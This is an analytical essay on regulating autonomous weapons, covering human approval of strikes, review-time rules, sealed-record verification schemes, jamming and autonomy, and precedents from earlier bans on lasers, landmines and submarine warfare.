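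Less than two weeks after the strike at Minab, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reported. By every published account, humans did make the final decision at Minab. Several people had the authority to reject the target, and the existing duty of precautions required them to verify it, so a treaty that required only human approval would have added nothing.

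### Drone crews who could see their victims

Russian drone operators who attacked Kherson, in southern Ukraine, from across the Dnipro river had a much better view of their targets. They watched through the drones' cameras and could see whom they were about to hit. In 2025 the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine found that they had deliberately attacked civilians there, and concluded that the attacks amounted to murder as a crime against humanity.

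Opponents of a treaty can use the Kherson drone attacks to argue that it would regulate the wrong thing. A person chose each victim, saw the victim and steered the drone until the last moment. The attacks would be at level 1 on Sharkey's scale, the level he calls ideal, and would pass O'Connell's test of timing. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered them. The operators' intentions were criminal, and the laws of war already forbade what they did.

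The attacks in Kherson also count against the hope that people who see their victims will show mercy. Orwell chose not to shoot a man he saw holding up his trousers, but these operators could see their victims too and attacked anyway. Arkin would argue that software able to recognise civilians might have blocked the attacks. Such software would help with a crew acting against orders, but an army that wanted to terrorise a city would not install it, or would switch it off.

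Supporters of a treaty can reply that a human decision may be necessary but not sufficient. A driving licence does not stop anyone from running a person over on purpose, but few people would abolish licences for that reason. Asaro never claimed that a human in the loop was enough, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave the ban on attacking civilians in place.

This is a fair answer to the claim that Kherson makes a treaty pointless, but supporters still need to say what good the human decision did there. It did not protect the victims. It does mean that a court could try individual operators and commanders, if they are ever arrested. It also limits the scale of the attacks, because each drone needs a willing crew. Drones that hunted by themselves would remove that limit. Kherson therefore supports Russell's argument about scale better than the argument from mercy.

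### Software that a ban would miss

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes Maven as a decision-support program that helped American forces identify their most important targets and choose weapons to attack them. The Tomahawks that hit the school flew to a place that people had approved, so they were not autonomous weapons in the sense used here. Neither a treaty banning every autonomous weapon nor the Red Cross proposal would have covered the Minab strike, or an Israeli air strike on a house whose owner Lavender had marked.

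The omission could matter more if a treaty succeeded. An army that could no longer send out drones to hunt for trucks might use software to find the trucks and have an officer approve the strikes at great speed. The officer's approval would make the attack legal under the treaty, even if the officer knew no more about each truck than the drone's commander would have known. Software also lets far fewer people do the work. Kahn and colleagues note that an American corps using Maven with twenty people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed over two thousand in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A smaller team costs less, but it also has fewer people who might notice that a target is a school.

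One way to close the gap is to widen the treaty by adopting Human Rights Watch's general duty of control over the use of force. Governments may resist because "decision-support system" can describe almost anything from a program that marks suspects to a digital map, and few armies would accept inspections of tools as ordinary as maps.

Negotiators could avoid defining the software by regulating the approval instead. A rule might specify what anyone who approves a strike must know and do, whether the target came from Maven, an analyst's notebook or an old database. Such a rule would have applied to the strike on the school, where the original mistake was human. But it would regulate how armies plan all their strikes, and military powers that already resist a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably resist this more.

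### Rules that could make approval real

The simplest rule would be a minimum time for reviewing each target. Half an hour would be ninety times the 20 seconds the Israeli officer described, and the rule would require few reviewers. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran and 13,000 in the first month. At half an hour each, reviewing the first 1,000 once would take 500 hours, which twenty people could do in a little over three eight-hour days. Reviewing all 13,000 within the month would take about 27 people working eight hours a day. A country able to carry out that many strikes could also pay for those reviewers, or for several times as many if each target needs more than one review.

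Some attacks cannot wait half an hour, such as when an officer's troops are under howitzer fire. A treaty would need an exception for such attacks, and armies would be tempted to call every attack urgent. The rule makes most sense for fixed sites that planners select beforehand, such as the building in Minab. Even there, an officer could leave the file open for half an hour without reading it.

A limit on how many strikes one person may approve per day would address tiredness, which a minimum review time does not. It would also stop a commander from giving a very long list to one compliant officer. O'Connor quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, who warns that operators already have an "exceedingly small" window to review intelligence. With a daily limit, an army that wanted to strike more targets would have to assign more reviewers.

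The reviewers at Minab needed independent evidence, such as a recent photograph. More time would not have helped if they had spent it rereading the same database entry. Suppose five reviewers each have an even chance of noticing that a target is wrong. All five will miss the mistake only once in 32 cases if they use separate evidence, but they may all miss it half the time if they rely on the same entry, which makes five reviewers no safer than one.

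American forces had already adopted something like this rule. Human Rights Watch (2026) says that in recent years they had used several sources of intelligence, consulted teams that studied the civilian surroundings, and confirmed that a target was lawful before approving a strike. But American doctrine still describes target vetting, an extra check on the accuracy of the intelligence, as an "optional process". One former official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip it on the opening day of a campaign. A treaty or a national law could make such checks compulsory and forbid approval when the latest image of a site is older than a set limit.

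Gathering fresh evidence takes a lot of time. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, American intelligence staff began updating several thousand old target records, and they needed more than a year to update the critical ones. Before the war with Iran, analysts reportedly updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites for later. Under a strict limit on the age of evidence, commanders could not have struck many of those sites until someone had checked them again. Some checks take much less work. For example, software could compare each target with public maps and send any mismatch to a person, though maps can be out of date too.

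Records of refusals would help to show whether the reviews were real. If about one name in ten is wrong, an officer who reviews 100 names carefully ought to reject some of them. An officer who approves all 100 is probably not checking, unless the evidence is too poor to reveal the mistakes. Officers who knew their refusals were being counted could reject a few names for show, so an army might also plant entries it knows are false and see how many its reviewers catch. Commanders could also be required to write down why they set aside a warning that information is old. At Minab, such a record would have shown investigators which people knew about the warnings, and having to write it might have made somebody hesitate.

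Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, thinks whether a person or a machine decides matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Lewis is right that an army which never studies its mistakes cannot know whether its software or its reviewers are any good. But a check after the strike comes too late for anyone the strike harmed, so it can only supplement a review beforehand.

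Treaty proposals address some of this in general terms. Human Rights Watch's 2020 elements and ICRAC's 2014 standards call for enough time to deliberate, but neither specifies how much. In a May 2025 draft, the CCW's expert group told states to take steps to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", but left each government to choose them. The text the group adopted in September 2026 requires human judgement only over autonomous weapons, so it would not apply to an officer approving a Tomahawk strike on a target that Maven recommended.

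The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers more software. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. It calls on states to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and guard against automation bias. But the declaration is not binding, and training in the limits of AI would not have connected the analyst's 2019 note to the database that Maven used.

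## Whether a ban could be verified and kept in wartime

A government that accepts limits on autonomous weapons will want to know whether its enemies are keeping to them. Inspectors can count tanks and missiles, but a drone that needs a person's approval to attack can be physically identical to one that doesn't. The two may differ only in their software, which a technician can change in minutes.

### Two drones that look the same

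Inspectors could in principle read a drone's control program, but Jürgen Altmann, the physicist who co-founded ICRAC, thinks armies would find this far too intrusive. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), he adds that even an inspection that found no violation would prove little, because the army could load a different version after the inspectors left. He quotes an American government commission on AI that called arms control for such weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

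Inspectors have told near-identical weapons apart before. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recounts that the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had the same first stage, but a 1987 treaty with the United States banned only the SS-20. The SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 one, so inspectors could distinguish them by measuring the neutrons coming through the casing. A drone's software emits nothing inspectors could measure this way.

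A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be much easier to check, because bomb bays and weapon mounts are visible from outside. Altmann would prefer such a ban, but about 40 countries already own armed drones, and he does not expect those countries to give them up.

### Sealed records of each attack

Altmann and Mark Gubrud proposed checking attacks afterwards instead of checking weapons in advance. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, sketched a scheme that Altmann later refined. It would work like this:

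1. During each attack, the control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander. The weapon records when it fired.
2. A program computes a short code, called a hash, from each record. Changing a single bit of the record would change the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. A tamper-proof "glass box", whose design is public, stores the hash and the time. The station also sends them by radio to a second glass box on the weapon.
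4. An international organisation collects the hashes, while the army keeps the records.
5. Months later, when the records no longer help the enemy, the organisation asks for some of them, either at random or because an attack looked suspicious. It recomputes the hashes and checks that they match.

An army could not rewrite its records after an attack went wrong, and the time stamps would show whether a weapon had fired before anybody gave the command. The video would show whether an officer had looked at a target for 20 seconds or 10 minutes. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is hard to prove who gave a command.

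The scheme is much weaker against an army that leaves attacks out of the records it submits. If an army submitted records of a million strikes and 1 per cent of them showed no human command, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those. But an army that wanted to cheat would not submit those records. The organisation would have to learn of strikes from other sources and then ask for the record of each one. The enemy would willingly supply a list, but it might include invented strikes.

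The volume of data is not a serious obstacle. The office of the President of Ukraine says that drones struck nearly 820,000 targets in 2025 and that the army records every strike. *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that the total passed a million in 2026. Units earn points for each verified strike and exchange them for drones and other equipment, so they have a strong reason to keep the footage. The footage proves that a drone hit something but may not show who chose the target.

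Most small attack drones also destroy themselves when they hit. Altmann proposes that these drones send their data to the control station just before they attack, though he acknowledges that the rules for them, and the ways an army might cheat, need more study. Jamming may cut the link at that moment. If an operator had already locked the drone onto a truck, the station could still keep a record of that choice, but not of which truck the drone hit. Treating every missing record as a breach of the treaty would punish armies for being jammed, but excusing missing records would let armies cheat and blame jamming.

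### Wreckage, trials and computer chips

Investigators can also examine crashed drones for signs that they were operating by themselves. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, argues that a drone very probably was if it had no means of receiving commands, and probably was not if it lacked a chip suited to AI. Finding such a chip proves little, because its software may only have helped a pilot to steer.

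Russia's V2U drone is a fairly clear case. Telegraf's *Угроза будущего* (2026) reports that in September 2025 the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov examined a third captured V2U and found no modem, which left it without any communications link. Earlier V2Us had carried modems. Kateryna Bondar and other experts used similar evidence after the petrol station strike in Zaporizhzhia.

A drone with both a radio and recognition software is harder to judge. Its wreckage may not show whether a pilot was still in control during the last minute, and its maker may have encrypted the logs or fitted a self-destruct device. Kallenborn cites a March 2021 UN report alleging that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone this way but acknowledged that Turkish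 systems could do it.

Observers watching from a distance might suspect a violation if a drone reacted faster than any pilot could, or if a swarm split into more groups than the available operators could steer. But Kallenborn warns that drones flying preset routes can look similar.

A trial of a banned autonomous weapon can look the same as a trial of a permitted drone. This weakens Gubrud and Altmann's hope that an army developing powerful autonomous weapons would need large trials, which are difficult to hide. *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, from the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET, describes a 2026 test of seven manufacturers' products. Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock onto a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. An observer on the ground could not tell whether the pilot or the software had picked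 out the vehicle.

Export controls work at an earlier stage. Gubrud and Altmann's treaty would forbid members to sell autonomous weapons or broker their sale, which could stop a large manufacturer from offering them openly. Controlling the parts is much harder. The V2U drone has a Japanese image sensor and a Chinese computer built around a module from the American company Nvidia. Customs officers might notice an order for thousands of such modules, but they cannot see what software the buyer will install. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) reports that one company mass-produces a guidance module for $50 to $100.

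Ukraine's experience suggests that controls can change what an industry builds without stopping it. China banned the sale of important drone parts to Ukraine, yet Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024, according to CSIS's March 2025 report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

### How jamming pushes armies towards autonomy

A small attack drone usually sends pictures by radio to a pilot up to 10 km away, who steers it until it hits. As the drone dives, trees and buildings get between it and the pilot, so the link often fails in the last few seconds. A jammer can cut the link much earlier by filling the frequency with noise. The drone then crashes or drifts past its target.

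"Target lock" software partly solves the problem of jamming by finishing an attack on a vehicle the pilot has already marked. A growing number of Ukrainian drones use it, according to UNIAN's *Украинские БПЛА научились поражать цель, даже когда РФ глушит связь с оператором*, which retells a Business Insider report.

If jamming covers the whole area, the pilot may lose the link before seeing a target to mark. The army can then give up the attack or let the drone look for a target by itself. A drone that can follow a truck already has much of the equipment it needs to search for one, including a camera and a computer.

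Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian drone team for six months in 2024 and 2025, reports in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) that 43 per cent of the team's sorties hit the intended target and that enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent. If the jammed drones had hit as often as the rest, the hit rate would have been about 62 per cent. These figures come from one team, which had no autonomous guidance to compare them with.

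CSIS reports a bigger improvement, with autonomous navigation raising the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. An army would then need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The report draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have products to sell, and its figure partly reflects the help that software gives to unskilled pilots. More importantly, the figure mostly concerns drones that finish an attack on a target a person chose, so a treaty that permitted target lock would let armies keep much of this advantage.

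Newer figures show rapid growth in AI-guided strikes but do not separate target lock from autonomous attack. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, says that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of 2026, but does not give the starting number. The ministry also says that a human still decides on each strike. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), a report for the defence publisher Janes, cites an unnamed defence source who said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, or about 110 a day, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting.

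A Janes reference work describes the Hornet as able to detect, track and attack targets autonomously. But Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that every system now on the battlefield has a human closely involved. Both could be right if Ukrainian crews choose the targets for a weapon that could choose its own. Outsiders cannot tell from the number of Hornets launched whether crews are choosing the targets.

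Russia publishes even less. In August its deputy defence minister, Yunus-bek Yevkurov, said the army was paying special attention to modules that find and strike targets by themselves, according to Sputnik's *俄军加大使用自行打击目标的带有人工智能无人机* (2026), but he gave no numbers. The state broadcaster RT reported that Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to President Zelensky, thought Russia had overtaken Ukraine. *Такие технологии Россия применяет давно* (Скубей, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Russian software can recognise a soldier by his weapon. If so, Russia has the technology for the kind of weapon that the Red Cross most wants to prohibit.

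Armies can sometimes overcome jamming without making drones autonomous. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands and cannot be jammed. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that the Russian and Ukrainian armies had trouble with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to fibre-optic ones instead. In one video, a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved away at the last moment. According to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026), cable-guided drones now make up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20 per cent.

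Drones controlled through a cable let a person direct the attack until the end, so they would satisfy even a strict treaty. But Jajcay notes that the cable can snag, that the drone cannot easily circle or turn back, and that a model with 10 km of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one. A Hornet drone can fly more than 200 km, much too far for a cable. It uses a Starlink satellite link, which can fail in a steep dive. The pressure towards autonomy is therefore greatest in long-range attacks on moving targets. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) describes such attacks on Russian supply convoys, which Ukrainian drones began hitting in large numbers in spring 2026.

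### Lasers, landmines and submarines

Earlier bans offer some evidence about whether armies would resist that pressure. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue that a ban's outcome depends partly on the weapon's military value compared with how horrible people find it, and partly on political and social conditions.

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has held well. It forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not rangefinders or lasers that temporarily dazzle. The banned weapons were not very useful, since an army that can aim a laser at a soldier's eyes can usually shoot the soldier. Doctors can recognise a burned retina, but it is harder to prove that the laser was designed to burn it. China had been marketing a blinding laser and the United States was developing lasers that could damage eyes, yet no army is known to have made blinding a regular method of war. Gubrud and Altmann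 point out that states respect the rule although it has no verification system. This precedent is encouraging only for bans on weapons that armies can easily do without.

Anti-personnel landmines were more valuable, because they cost little and slow down infantry even when nobody is guarding the minefield. More than 160 countries nevertheless joined the 1997 treaty, and its members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Breaches are fairly easy to spot, because mines stay in the ground and injure people, and campaigners publish regular reports on who uses them.

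The treaty banning antipersonnel mines has a verification problem like the one with drones. It allows a Claymore mine, which sprays steel balls in one direction, if a soldier sets it off, but bans it if it has a tripwire. Inspectors looking at a Claymore in a warehouse cannot know how troops will use it. Governments accepted the distinction anyway, and investigators can look for tripwires after an attack, although a drone's software leaves less evidence.

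Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the landmine ban because they feared a Russian invasion. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Russia had never joined the treaty and had laid mines across Ukraine. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty.

Withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty normally takes effect after six months, but a country that is at war by then must wait until the fighting ends. Ukraine avoided this wait in July 2025 by declaring that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no procedure for suspension and several members objected. Most members kept to the ban for a quarter of a century, but some of those that felt most threatened left.

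The interwar rules on submarines failed much faster. A 1930 treaty and a 1936 protocol, which Germany accepted, forbade a submarine to sink a merchant ship before its crew and passengers were safe, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. To comply, a submarine usually had to surface, where a merchant ship's gun or an aircraft could destroy it. The rule removed the submarine's main advantage, its ability to attack unseen.

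On 3 September 1939, the day Britain entered the war, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than 100 people. Its captain said he had mistaken the liner for an armed ship. Germany denied responsibility, and somebody replaced the page in the submarine's log. A sealed record would have exposed the forgery, but it would hardly have saved the rule against attacking such ships without warning. Germany dropped its restrictions in stages, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. At Nuremberg, the judges found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rules but did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because the British and Americans had fought in similar ways.

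A ban on all autonomous weapons would cover some that, like the submarine, are hard to restrict without making them much less useful. For example, requiring a person to choose each target may remove most of the value of a drone that can find trucks far behind a heavily jammed front. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people has better prospects, because the public finds these weapons especially disturbing and armies have other ways to attack infantry, including cable-guided drones. But violations would be harder to detect than the use of mines or attacks on merchant ships, because a soldier killed by an autonomous drone has the same wounds as one killed by a piloted drone.

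### Promising not to use them first

A country could build autonomous weapons but promise not to use them unless an enemy did so first. The philosopher Thomas Simpson raised this possibility in a University of Oxford talk, *Should countries that comply with the laws of war adopt a no-first-use*. The usual argument for the weapons is that a country without them would fall behind its rivals, and Simpson adds in his abstract that an adversary's promises are hard to verify. He asks whether a no-first-use policy could reconcile this case with the widespread opposition to the weapons, but leaves the question open.

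One clear advantage of the policy is that an army with autonomous weapons in reserve would lose less if its enemy cheated, so it would have less need to inspect the enemy's drones in advance. The 1925 Geneva Protocol on poison gas worked partly in this way, because many members reserved the right to reply in kind. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany both had large stocks of gas but did not use it against each other in battle. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia a few years earlier, and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not retaliate on a similar scale.

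A no-first-use promise would do little to protect a rebel group or a crowd of protesters. It also requires establishing who used the weapons first, which depends on the same uncertain evidence from wreckage and missing records. In the war in Ukraine, either army could probably point to an enemy attack and declare itself released from the promise. Because the weapons would stay in production, the promise would not address Russell's concern about their spread. Asaro would object that a machine's decision to kill is no more acceptable in retaliation.

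Governments could also agree on a non-binding code. They can do this quickly and update the code as technology changes, and military powers that refuse a treaty might accept it. But Lisa Bergstrom, a technology and security specialist, argued in a letter published in the Arms Control Association's *Keep Human Control Over New Weapons* (2019) that anything short of a binding treaty would probably be too weak to influence the states keenest on autonomous weapons. Altmann similarly expects the non-binding guidelines that CCW members adopted in 2019 to do little to prevent an arms race.

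A code could at least help test verification. Altmann suggests that governments could try sealed records voluntarily, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes. An army accused of an autonomous attack could then release its record and prove that nobody had altered it since it was sealed. Armies would also learn whether the system worked under jamming before they had to rely on it.

### A treaty without the great powers

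Bergstrom also doubted that a treaty negotiated outside the CCW would work, because any controls need the support of the countries with the most advanced programmes. Treaty advocates reply that waiting for those countries gives them a veto. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, recommends copying the negotiations for the cluster munitions convention, in which willing governments set a deadline, allowed voting and included campaign groups. Such a treaty could stigmatise the weapons even in countries that stayed out, and its standards could spread.

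The landmine treaty is good evidence that a ban can influence countries that don't join it. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, yet open international trade in anti-personnel mines almost disappeared, and the United States restricted its own use of mines for long periods. The effect on countries at war was much weaker. Russia used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to supply some to the Ukrainian army. Members can also leave such treaties, as Lithuania did when it withdrew from the cluster munitions convention in March 2025.

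Stigma may work less well on software than on mines. When a factory stops making mines, its customers face a shortage, but anyone who already has a drone can copy a recognition program at almost no cost. Campaigners would also need to show that a particular attack was autonomous before they could shame anyone for it.

A treaty among willing states could still affect the companies that make autonomous weapons in large numbers. To sell to member states, a manufacturer might have to leave out the function that searches for people, or keep separate versions for other customers. Banks and engineers might avoid the company. This could make the weapons scarcer and more expensive for small armies and armed groups, which often rely on equipment that others designed, though it would not disarm Russia in the middle of a war.

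Members would take a risk by giving up weapons that a hostile neighbour kept, as Finland and the Baltic states concluded about mines. They would risk less if the treaty let them keep air defences, target lock and cable-guided drones. The treaty could also let members withdraw with notice in peacetime, although they might then leave when war seemed likely, which is when the rule would matter most.
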